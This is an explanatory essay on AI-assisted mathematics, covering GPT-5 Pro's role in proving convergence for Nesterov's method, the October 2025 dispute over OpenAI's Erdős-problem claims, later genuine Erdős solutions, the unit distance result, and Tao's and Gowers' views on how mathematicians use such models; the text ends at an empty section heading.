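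Friction that fades too quickly could keep the ball from ever settling. The first version of Jang and Ryu's paper describes a valley with a flat floor from $-1$ to $1$ and rising walls on either side. If the friction is $r/t$, the ball's speed falls in proportion to $1/t^r$ as it crosses the floor. When $r$ is less than 1, the ball could cover an infinite distance on level ground, so it always reaches the other wall, climbs a little and rolls back. Its height tends to zero, but its position does not converge.

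For $r$ above 3, mathematicians had already proved that the ball always comes to rest at one minimiser. The case $r = 3$, which corresponds to Nesterov's method, lies right on the boundary of what their technique could handle. Attouch, Chbani and Riahi (2017) call it "the critical case" in *Rate of convergence of the Nesterov accelerated gradient method*.

### The proof

Let $f_\star$ be the minimum value of $f$ and let $a$ be any minimiser. Jang and Ryu use a quantity that earlier researchers had already studied, the energy

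$$E_a(t) = t^2\,(f(X) - f_\star) + \tfrac12\,\lVert t\dot X + 2(X-a)\rVert^2.$$

The double bars stand for length. The first term measures how high the ball is, with a weight that grows over time, and the second combines its velocity with its position relative to $a$.

This energy never increases. The derivative of $t\dot X + 2(X-a)$ is $t\ddot X + 3\dot X$, which by the equation of motion is exactly $-t\,\nabla f(X)$. This is where the 3 in the friction matters. The terms containing velocity then cancel, leaving

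$$\frac{d}{dt}E_a(t) = 2t\,\big(f(X) - f_\star - \langle \nabla f(X),\, X-a\rangle\big) \le 0,$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The expression in the large brackets cannot be positive because a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes.

Since $E_a$ never rises and can't go below zero, it approaches a limit. It also follows that the height above the minimum is at most $E_a(0)/t^2$, so the height tends to zero. $E_a$ also bounds the length of $t\dot X + 2(X-a)$, and integrating this bound shows that the ball never gets further from $a$ than it was at the start.

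A ball that stays within a bounded region must have at least one cluster point, a place to which it keeps coming back, arbitrarily close and arbitrarily late. Every cluster point is a minimiser because the height tends to zero. If there is only one, the ball converges to it. So suppose there are two, $a$ and $b$, and subtract their energies. The height term is the same in both, and so is the term with the squared speed, so both disappear. Let

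$$d(t) = \lVert X-a\rVert^2 - \lVert X-b\rVert^2,$$

which is negative when the ball is closer to $a$ and positive when it is closer to $b$. Expanding the squares gives

$$t\,d'(t) + 2\,d(t) = E_a(t) - E_b(t).$$

The function $f$ has vanished from the left-hand side. However complicated the landscape is, $d$ obeys a simple linear equation, and the right-hand side approaches a limit, $H_\infty$, because each energy does. Multiplying by $t$ turns the left-hand side into the derivative of $t^2 d(t)$, so integrating from some starting time $t_0$ gives

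$$d(t) = \frac{t_0^2}{t^2}\,d(t_0) + \frac{1}{t^2}\int_{t_0}^{t} s\,\big(E_a(s)-E_b(s)\big)\,ds.$$

The first term tends to zero. The second is a kind of average over the ball's whole history, with more weight on later times, and it tends to $H_\infty/2$. So $d(t)$ approaches a limit.

But $d(t)$ approaches $-\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ at the times when the ball comes back to $a$, and $+\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ at the times when it comes back to $b$. Since $d(t)$ has a single limit, these two values must be equal, so $\lVert a-b\rVert = 0$ and $a$ and $b$ are the same point. The ball therefore has only one cluster point and converges to it.

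### From the ball back to the algorithm

The algorithm moves in separate steps, so the derivatives have to become differences. Nesterov's method has an energy of its own that never increases from one step to the next. Let $d_k$ be the discrete version of $d(t)$, the squared distance from $x_k$ to $a$ minus its squared distance to $b$. Subtracting the energies for $a$ and $b$ now shows that

$$d_{k+1} + (t_k - 1)(d_{k+1} - d_k)$$

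approaches a limit, and one has to show that $d_k$ itself does too.

A lemma by Boţ, Chenchene, Csetnek and Hulett does this in one step. It states that if $d_{k+1} + \varphi_k(d_{k+1}-d_k)$ tends to a limit, where the $\varphi_k$ are positive and the sum of all the $1/\varphi_k$ is infinite, then $d_k$ tends to the same limit. For Nesterov's method, $\varphi_k = t_k - 1$ is never more than $k$, so the sum is at least $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, which is infinite. The lemma does not hold in general if the sum is finite. Bauschke and Moursi give an example with $\varphi_k = k^2$ in which the combined expression is always 0 but $d_k$ tends to about 0.272. The rest of the argument is the same as for the ball.

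### Twelve hours with GPT-5 Pro

Ryu says in OpenAI's episode that he spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and got nowhere. He then worked on it with GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of ChatGPT at the time, from 8 p.m. to midnight on three evenings.

Jang and Ryu estimated that about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. When a wrong argument contained an idea that seemed new, they asked the model to develop the idea. Ryu corrected a calculation mistake in an early proof, kept the correct steps in a prompt that grew longer and longer, and told the model which approaches to give up. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) puts the number of approaches at nearly a dozen. Ryu also found that the model was better at checking an argument in a new chat than in the one where it had written it. Before he announced the result, he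 checked the proof more than three times and had a student verify it.

It's less clear who took the decisive step. In the paper, Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with producing the final argument. OpenAI gave Ryu more of the credit in its November 2025 account. There, the model supplied several key steps but could not assemble them into a proof. It proposed a way to restructure the equations that was "not correct as written", and Ryu saw what was useful in it and developed it on his own. In OpenAI's February 2026 article, Ryu guided the AI until it "cracked the problem". The chat log that Jang and Ryu published comes from a later run, so it doesn't settle the question. In all three accounts, the important idea came from the model, and Ryu had to recognise it among many bad ones.

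The time saved is also hard to estimate. Ryu guesses in the episode that he would have needed perhaps a month without ChatGPT, and elsewhere he has put the speed-up at between 3 and 10 times. But the 12 hours he spent over those three evenings followed 40 hours of failure, which must have taught him a good deal about what doesn't work, so the proof took more than 12 hours in all. On the other hand, he told OpenAI that without the model he would have given up after three days, as mathematicians often have to do, and so would not have found a proof.

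### One prompt, with a hint

After the announcement, the computer scientist James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt that could get GPT-5 Pro to produce a proof without further conversation. The prompt contains the equation for the ball and instructions to show that $X(t)$ converges to a minimiser and not to search the web. Its last sentence is a suggestion to look at pairs of possible cluster points and what happens to them along the ball's path. Jang and Ryu tried the prompt in October 2025 and report getting a correct proof on the third attempt.

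They describe the last sentence as a mild hint, and the only one, but it is a bigger hint than that suggests. By their own account, Ryu and other specialists had missed the crucial step of subtracting the energies of two cluster points, and the prompt includes an instruction to think about two cluster points. Specialists often compare pairs in this way, so the hint doesn't give away the whole idea. But because the solution was already known, the prompt could also leave out the wrong turns. It calls for a proof of convergence, and before October nobody knew that convergence was the right answer.

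The proof in the published log also has a gap. GPT-5 Pro changed the energy by subtracting the integral of $s\,(f(X(s)) - f_\star)$ up to the current time, then asserted that the new energy could not fall below some fixed level. This doesn't follow, because the height $f(X(s)) - f_\star$ is known to shrink at least as fast as a constant times $1/s^2$, so the integrand might shrink only like $1/s$, whose integral grows without limit. Boţ and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether bounds of this kind hold when the friction is exactly $3/t$. The model then used the doubtful bound to find moments when the ball is near a cluster point and almost at rest.

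A specialist could repair this in a few lines, because the original energy and the linear equation for $d(t)$ make the extra integral unnecessary. The log's central idea, subtracting two energies, is sound. It is impressive that the model found the key to the problem from a single prompt, but the log is not the complete proof that Jang and Ryu take it to be.

Nobody can repeat the test under the original conditions because OpenAI has withdrawn that version of GPT-5 Pro. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, finds the paper online if it can search the web. It also solves the problem when told not to search, but its training data may have included the published proof.

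When Jang and Ryu asked GPT-5 and later versions to prove the result for the algorithm without the ball, the models failed. Given the finished proof for the ball and a statement of the theorem for the algorithm, ChatGPT translated the proof from one prompt. Jang and Ryu therefore give much of the credit to the differential equation, and doubt that anyone would have found the solution without it. People had made that simplification eleven years earlier. Jang and Ryu's tests ended with GPT-5.2, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so they may not fail in the same way.

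### How hard was the problem?

On X, Ryu posted the proof for the ball on 21 October and a proof for the algorithm on 24 October. The same day, Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen sent him a manuscript with their own proof for the algorithm, which built on his first post but was independent of his second. Their result was more general because it covered FISTA and infinite-dimensional spaces.

They call Ryu's argument for the ball "surprisingly simple" but his first argument for the algorithm "unnecessarily convoluted". The paper's shorter version uses the lemma on sequences, which Boţ and colleagues had pointed out to Jang and Ryu. So once the idea of subtracting energies was public, three experts needed only three days to do the rest, and did it more neatly than Ryu and ChatGPT had at first. Jang and Ryu think they could have done the second step without AI in a day or two.

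So the model's real contribution is the proof for the ball. Jang and Ryu call it quite simple in hindsight and accept that people could have found it unaided. It fits on about a page and uses only undergraduate calculus and an energy that specialists had been writing down for years. But those specialists had not found the proof, and Jang and Ryu explain that most earlier work followed an approach that works for $r$ above 3 and doesn't seem to extend to 3 itself.

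Finding a short proof that experts have overlooked is a nearly ideal task for a model that can try many ideas quickly, provided that an expert rejects most of them. Ryu picked the problem partly because he suspected that it had such a proof. His success is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 Pro was already a useful research tool in 2025, but much weaker evidence that it could have handled a problem with a long solution.

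The result has held up well, and other mathematicians are using the idea. *A Nesterov-Accelerated Primal-Dual Splitting Algorithm for Convex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2026) calls the two teams' work a breakthrough and borrows the comparison of two cluster points to prove that a new algorithm converges. *Trajectory convergence and $o(t^{-2})$ rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) uses a similar argument for problems with constraints. Bauschke and Moursi have rewritten the proof for FISTA so that undergraduates can follow it.

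### The extension that failed

The first version of Jang and Ryu's paper also included a theorem beyond the critical case, which stated that for friction $r/t$ with $r$ between 1 and 3, the ball still converges if the set of minimisers is bounded. ChatGPT had generated the argument for it, and Jang and Ryu had not checked it carefully enough. They later found an error that invalidated all of it, and withdrew the claim.

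The faulty proof looks almost the same as the correct one. It subtracts two energies, gets a linear equation for $d(t)$ and integrates it. The result is

$$d(t) = \frac{H_\infty}{r-1}\,t^{3-r} + (\text{a remainder that grows more slowly than } t^{3-r}).$$

If $H_\infty$ were not zero, $d(t)$ would grow without limit, which is impossible for a ball that stays in a bounded region. So $H_\infty = 0$. The next step was to conclude that $d(t)$ tends to zero, but $H_\infty = 0$ removes only the first term. For $r = 2$, we know only that the remainder grows more slowly than $t$, so it could still grow or oscillate forever. When $r = 3$, the factor $t^{3-r}$ equals 1, so the remainder does tend to zero. The mistake is easy to miss because the same step is valid in the main theorem but not in the extension.

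Jang and Ryu admit that they gave this part less scrutiny because it was not their main result. Their paper now presents the episode as a small cautionary example of the wider problem of unchecked AI proofs. It also states that for $r$ from 1 up to 3, the question of whether the ball converges is open, with not even a partial result.

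## Did the models find new answers to Erdős problems or old ones?

The question Ryu settled was clearly open, because a small group of specialists had been working on it for years. The Erdős problems, the other case Bubeck relies on in the episode, are less clear-cut. Some already had answers in papers that nobody had connected with Erdős, and in October 2025 OpenAI staff announced a batch of these old answers in words that made them sound new. Genuinely new solutions followed within months.

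Erdős wrote about 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, in print and in letters. Bubeck remarks that not all the questions were interesting. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years at a time and offered prizes for solutions, from $10 up into the thousands. Thomas Bloom began collecting the questions in early 2023 because he could not keep track of which ones people had solved. He put a couple of hundred on a website, half expecting nobody else to use it.

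Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that by 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Bloom decides the status of each problem, and "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. He also has to decide what the question is where Erdős was vague. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before OpenAI took an interest, 111 problems moved from open to solved, and in some cases the solution was years old.

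### October 2025, post by post

In the first post, on 11 or 12 October (accounts differ), Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) shows that he put the inverted commas around "solved" himself. Sellke, a mathematician on Bubeck's team, then tried the model on the rest of the list. He reported that it had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others.

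On Friday 17 October Bubeck dropped the caveats and posted that the model had found solutions, without making clear that they came from old papers. The AI critic Gary Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that the post reached 100,000 people. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

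Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's and Bubeck's posts were taken down and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The following week Bubeck published a long explanation. He conceded that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion", said he had meant the one about problem 339 as a joke, and accepted that the moment called for a more serious tone.

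The post about problem 339 is good evidence in Bubeck's favour, because it told the same audience exactly what kind of result this was only days before the row. He seems more likely to have assumed people would remember than to have set out to deceive them, though Marcus writes that he knows nobody who believes Bubeck's explanation. Weil can't be excused in the same way, because his phrase "previously unsolved" was false.

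In the episode six months later, Bubeck tells much of this accurately. He explains what "open" means on Bloom's site, says the ten solutions were already in the literature, and calls his tweet "infamous". But he blames the trouble on people misunderstanding the tweet, and describes the aftermath as a feud with Google. He doesn't mention Weil's post, his own deletion or Bloom's correction. A listener would conclude that a competitor had started a dispute over an ambiguous phrase, but it was Bloom, the mathematician who runs the list, who corrected the claim.

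### Papers that never mention Erdős

Bubeck calls what GPT-5 did deep literature search. He says the model scanned thousands of papers and found the answer in an unrelated field, in a paper whose author was not trying to solve an Erdős problem and used different mathematical language. GPT-5 therefore also had to work out that the two questions were the same.

The same mathematical question can be worded in very different ways. One of the ten problems in OpenAI's August 2026 announcement starts with a set of points and a line between every pair, with each line in one of $k$ colours. The problem is to find how many points there can be before a triangle with all three sides the same colour becomes unavoidable. With two colours, this happens at six points. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that he once worked on the problem in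 another form, which was to find how many networks without triangles it takes to cover all the lines between $n$ points. The two forms are equivalent because, if no triangle has all three sides the same colour, the lines of each colour form a network without triangles. But a keyword search for the first form would miss a paper on the second that didn't use the word "colour".

Erdős left his problems scattered across many disorganised sources, according to Sawhney and Sellke, which makes the search harder. They say mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that others had already solved. Their paper reports finding partial progress on ten further problems in the existing literature, one fewer than Sellke's post had claimed.

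Ryu gives the episode's best reason to care about this. Many papers are so specialised that perhaps five living people will want to read them, and 20 years later nobody does. A model that has read such a paper can point to it when someone needs it. Even while rebuking OpenAI, Bloom called GPT-5's searching "already useful and impressive enough". eWeek reports that Terence Tao also saw AI's real power in speeding up jobs such as literature review.

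A successful search is easy to confirm because anyone can read the paper it finds, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such paper exists. When somebody announces a "new" solution to an Erdős problem, the word means that nobody has yet found an older one, just as "open" on Bloom's site means that he has not yet seen a solution.

### Problems 333, 728 and 1196

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They noticed that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, and said it was the first Erdős problem that an LLM had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another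 user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. It was the second time this had happened to Barreto, who asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Problem 397 was a similar case. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, including this one, but Liu notes that it had been a question on China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test.

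On 4 January Barreto and Price had better luck with problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. The software engineer Nat Sothanaphan tells the story in an appendix to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a formal proof. The wording on Bloom's site was vague, so it wasn't clear that they had proved what Erdős meant. A further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro settled this, and Aristotle produced a second formal proof on 6 January. A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier papers behind supposed AI solutions, found none this time. Sothanaphan calls 728 the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution known.

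Solving problem 728 was a first, but a small one. Liu groups it with the "low-hanging fruit", open but minor problems that were solved with known methods. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in early 2026 that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad question.

Problem 1196, which Erdős posed in 1966, was harder. It asks how large a primitive set can be, meaning a set of whole numbers none of which divides another. The primes form one, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Size needs a careful definition because such sets can be infinite. Nature reports that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into the language of probability. GPT solved the problem without that step. The paper came out in May 2026, and its authors include Barreto, Price, Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford.

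The two cases suggest different reasons why a problem might stay open. Few people had tried 728, while able people had tried 1196 but had all started in the same direction. A model that approaches a problem like 1196 directly can succeed without reasoning more deeply than they did.

### Are there more than ten?

In the episode, Bubeck says ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models have now produced "more than 10 actual solutions" to Erdős problems. He describes the solutions as completely new and publishable in top combinatorics journals. The Decoder reports that he called them publishable in "academic journals", which is a much lower standard.

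The count is believable. Besides problems 728 and 1196, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved several others by the end of January, and OpenAI's internal models may have solved more. But Bubeck names none of the ten. OpenAI had already withdrawn one list of ten by then, so a second list with problem numbers would have been more useful than another total.

The claim about top journals is much harder to support. The solution to Problem 1196 may well meet that standard, but the solution to Problem 728 almost certainly doesn't, and neither do most of the January solutions if Liu and Litt are right about how easy they were. Saying that OpenAI's models "completely obtained" the solution to 728 is also generous, because Harmonic's system wrote the formal proof.

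OpenAI's own researchers did not do most of the work either. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most new results in the first months of 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, despite the attention from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups. This reflects well on the public models. It also means that Bubeck's "we have" includes discoveries by people like Barreto and Price, who chose the problems, devised the prompts and arranged the checking.

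Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise, and repeated this until the argument looked sound. He admits that he can't verify the results himself, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

### Two runs by Google DeepMind

Hobbyists post their successes, and nobody knows how many prompts failed. Google DeepMind has published two runs with a known number of problems.

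Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, went through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. An AI checker narrowed the model's output to candidate solutions for 212 of them. Human experts judged 63 of these technically correct, but only 13 gave a meaningful answer to the question Erdős had asked. Most of the other 50 were valid proofs of an unintended reading of the problem, often an easy one. Of the 13, eight were already in the literature and five seemed to be new.

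The rate of new solutions was therefore 5 in 700, or about 0.7%. The count of five is provisional. A week after the paper first appeared, Feng and colleagues reclassified problem 935 because the model had independently rediscovered a known result. Quanta Magazine reports four new solutions and nine old ones, but the paper's February version lists five and eight.

Feng and colleagues also raise the risk of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may reproduce an old proof from its training data without indicating the source. A human author who did this would usually have some chance of remembering the source. With a model, the only safeguard is a thorough search afterwards, and Bloom had already missed the eight old solutions.

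The second run used a stricter test. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system of several cooperating agents that can use AlphaProof, the company's Olympiad prover, to help with individual steps. The system works in Lean, so the researchers used only the 353 open problems already translated into formal language. It solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem, but the full cost of the nine solutions includes the money spent on the 344 failures.

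These two percentages don't show a trend, because the first team had human experts judge proofs in ordinary prose, while the second counted only proofs that a computer had accepted. Adamczewski and Bloom later got a similar figure, 3%, from a much stronger model on problems that Bloom had picked for being hard. All three tests indicate that a model given a random open Erdős problem in 2026 would nearly always fail.

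Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems their system settled had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Tao made a related point in a March 2026 conversation with Mark Chen of OpenAI on the company's forum. He said that a few famous problems attract everybody while a long tail of others gets almost no attention, and that AI can help most with the neglected ones, especially where checking is reliable. He and Chen also noted that frontier research still depends on human judgment and creativity. A neglected problem can be open for 50 years without being hard, so we can't infer much from its age about the ability of whoever solves it.

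Clearing away such problems is still worth doing. When Bloom set up the site, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave the interesting and difficult ones. The number of solved problems on the site rose from about 420 in October 2025 to 565 when Quanta Magazine's article appeared, although some may have been already solved when they were added.

Tao also keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its senior authors, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tallied the entries up to 30 June 2026, eight months after the row over Weil's post. They counted 57 problems on which AI had worked alone and 77 on which it had helped by searching the literature. The groups may overlap, and an entry need not be a complete solution. Still, AI had found old work on more Erdős problems than it had tackled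 by itself. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because it mixes the two kinds of result.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the unit distance problem, which is too well known for obscurity to explain the result. Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement of $n$ points could have many more pairs at distance 1 than a rescaled square grid. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

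Gaussian integers help explain where the grid's pairs come from. These are numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$, and each grid point can be treated as one. Its distance from the origin is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The grid can be rescaled so that any distance $\sqrt m$ becomes the unit, so the aim is to find an $m$ that is a sum of two squares in as many ways as possible. From any grid point, 8 others lie at distance $\sqrt 5$, 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$ and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$.

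The doubling comes from factorisation. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 splits into $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor of each gives

$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i,$$

and both of these have length $\sqrt{65}$. Each further prime of the right kind (17, 29, 37 and so on) doubles the number of choices again. But the primes keep getting larger, so $m$ grows very fast, and the grid has to be big enough to contain steps of that length. This is why the number of neighbours per point grows only like $n^{C/\log\log n}$.

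According to OpenAI, its model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory. In these systems one ordinary prime can split into many factors, so a few small primes give far more combinations of the same length. Roughly speaking, the model then turned those numbers into points in the plane. It also had to show that suitable systems exist at every scale without becoming unmanageably complicated. For this it used class field towers, in which each number system sits inside a larger one and the complexity stays tightly controlled, and a theory by Golod and Shafarevich, which shows that some of these towers never end.

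With Sawin's exponent, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1.014}$ pairs, which is $n^{0.014}$ times the number of points. That factor is only about 25 when $n = 10^{100}$, far more points than there are atoms in the visible universe. But it keeps growing as a fixed power of $n$, which Erdős thought impossible. The true maximum is still unknown, since the best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

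In a paper that accompanied OpenAI's announcement, Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. In the same paper, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called the construction "definitely an intimidating" one. Other mathematicians soon used the idea, which is better evidence of its value than praise. Within weeks, Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another old Erdős conjecture, which held that a set of numbers must grow quickly under either addition or multiplication. The whole-number version remains open.

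OpenAI found the result while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement does not say how many problems were in the collection. The result shows how good the model can be, but readers can't calculate how often it succeeds without that number.

### Is recombination enough?

After telling the Erdős story, Bubeck asks whether scientific progress is just a matter of combining existing pieces and reasoning a little on top, or whether it also needs sparks of genius that only people have. In the first case, models could extend human knowledge without limit. He leaves the question open, but he doubts that even Einstein's relativity, the usual example of such a spark, counts as one.

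The unit distance proof fits both views. Algebraic number theorists had known its tools for decades, so in one sense the model recombined known methods. But nobody had successfully applied those tools to this problem, and most experts believed the conjecture. The number theorist Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Asked whether the proof has taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry, Bloom answers with only "a moderated yes". He expects AI to keep revealing unexpected connections and "pushing the existing technical machinery to its limit".

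Gowers tried to be more precise in his August essay, which begins with the fact that nearly all the famous AI results up to then were examples or counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* argues that a proof has to cover every case, whereas a counterexample requires only one object, and you can keep guessing until you find it. This is too simple for the unit distance problem, where the model needed infinitely many arrangements and a proof that they all worked.

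Gowers doesn't think that logical form explains the pattern either. By Vinogradov's theorem, every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this means that a number exists beyond which the claim always holds, but no one would call that number an example. Gowers focuses instead on how people find proofs. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make a huge number of failed attempts, so they should do well wherever the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Testing a conjecture on a stock of familiar objects works this way. Choosing an object at random and showing that it probably has the right properties often does too. He reports that an AI solution often amazes experts at first, but that they then look closely and decide a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

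Other methods depend on judging whether an unfinished idea is promising, which Gowers calls having a "nose". A mathematician may start to prove the opposite of what they want and learn from where the attempt fails, or repair a failed example step by step. If a proof takes 6 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are a million paths, and a fast machine can try them all. With 20 steps there are $10^{20}$, too many to try, but someone who can reject eight of the ten moves at every step has only about a million left. On this picture, recombination works very well for short searches and could work for long ones, but only with good judgment about which moves to reject.

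In August Gowers found that GPT-5.6 Pro lacked this judgment. Its answers often included a claim to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but less so after five such claims with no real progress. He thinks models might be slow to improve here because published proofs leave out the false starts that would teach a learner which directions are fruitful, and because a machine that can search so widely has less need to be selective. He also says that models will probably develop this judgment quite soon, and suggests penalising them in training for exploring too many dead ends.

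The pattern he started from did not last long, because in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result that was in no sense a counterexample. It is harder to tell whether the model showed mathematical instinct, because Alpöge directed the search and the proof is too long for people to easily judge how natural its argument is.

Gowers points out that even a brilliant idea from a model would leave some doubt, because it might come from an obscure paper in the training data. The ten problems of October 2025 raised the same difficulty, but here a literature search may not resolve it. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points a certain finite geometry can hold with no three in a line. The method was unlike anything he had considered and gave much stronger bounds than before, and mathematicians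 rushed to find other uses for it.

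## Do Fields Medal winners use these models in their daily work?

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, made his August complaint about GPT-5.6 Pro after trying it on a question of his own. Almost four months earlier, in OpenAI's episode, Bubeck had said that models were already helping Fields medallists "in their day-to-day work". He didn't name any, so the only way to check his claim is to look at what medallists have said and shown in public.

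The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years to two to four mathematicians under 40. The medal recognises past research and promise (Hygema, *A Notre Dame Connection to a 2026 Fields Medal*), and people often compare it to a Nobel Prize. The latest winners are Yu Deng, John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman and Hong Wang (Simons Foundation, *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians*, 2026).

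A medallist's praise for a model's proof doesn't show that the medallist uses the model. Gowers and Tsimerman both praised the unit distance proof in the paper that accompanied OpenAI's announcement, but the company's model had produced the proof without them. Tao is a coauthor of the paper on Erdős problem 1196, but Quanta Magazine counts that solution among the results of Barreto and Price, so his coauthorship doesn't show that he used a model himself.

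### Tao's searches, plots and lemmas

Tao, who won the medal in 2006, has given the clearest account of a medallist's routine. On 4 March 2026, less than eight weeks before the episode, he spoke with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, at a mathematics institute at UCLA. According to the transcript, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he said that some AI tools have become so normal that "we just use them all the time".

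He uses AI to search the literature, which he thinks it now does better than traditional search tools. He also has it write code. As a pure mathematician he doesn't need much code, but it has changed how he approaches a problem, because he now plots things. If he thinks a statement is true, he asks an AI to try to prove it. If he knows how to prove a lemma but can't be bothered to do the calculation by hand, he has an AI do it.

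Later in the conversation Tao divides research into six jobs: finding problems, thinking of strategies, choosing between them, carrying one out, checking the result and explaining it. Most of what he delegates to AI is carrying out a strategy. He had not found AI useful "at the deepest level", when he is working on a problem with pen and paper or with a colleague, because he could not yet discuss mathematics with it well enough. A lemma he already knows how to prove is also about the safest thing to delegate, because he is likely to notice a wrong answer.

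Bubeck's phrase "day-to-day" fits this account, but Tao was mostly getting help with chores. A listener who has just heard about solved Erdős problems might imagine more ambitious uses.

Tao's work with AlphaEvolve in 2025 was more ambitious. He, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two Google DeepMind mathematicians gave the system a new problem every day or two for a few months. They chose the problems and learned how to word the prompts. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where none of them was an expert. But AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, so Tao's work depended on a partnership with Google DeepMind that most mathematicians don't have, and it isn't evidence about OpenAI's models.

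### Tao's congress lecture

In July 2026 Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he says he used AI to search the literature, make diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his slides into a paper. These are again supporting tasks, though the essay didn't require him to prove any theorems.

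Tao asks his readers to assume that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks, whether or not they believe or like it. He says mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to develop theories, understand the world and train students. In the past these goals went together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people learned and which eventually reached the textbooks. Counting solved problems was therefore a fair way to measure progress towards all the goals.

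A machine that produces solutions directly can break this connection. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He divides the life of a result into five stages: proving it, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the field's standard theory. AI has sped up the first two stages in many cases, but it can do least to speed up the last, which is the slowest and, in his view, the most valuable. He therefore expects "proof abundance", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can digest them.

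His most specific criticism is of the models' writing. The spelling and formatting are nearly flawless, but the text often gives trivial points too much space and the new idea too little, or even obscures the idea. It also often fails to relate the result to earlier work.

Tao expects models to become better at exposition, but he thinks a proof can be too smooth. Human authors who struggled with a step often leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. When he was young, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

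His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. A mathematician could still get an entire proof from a model and satisfy the rule by studying it thoroughly afterwards.

### Gowers and Tsimerman

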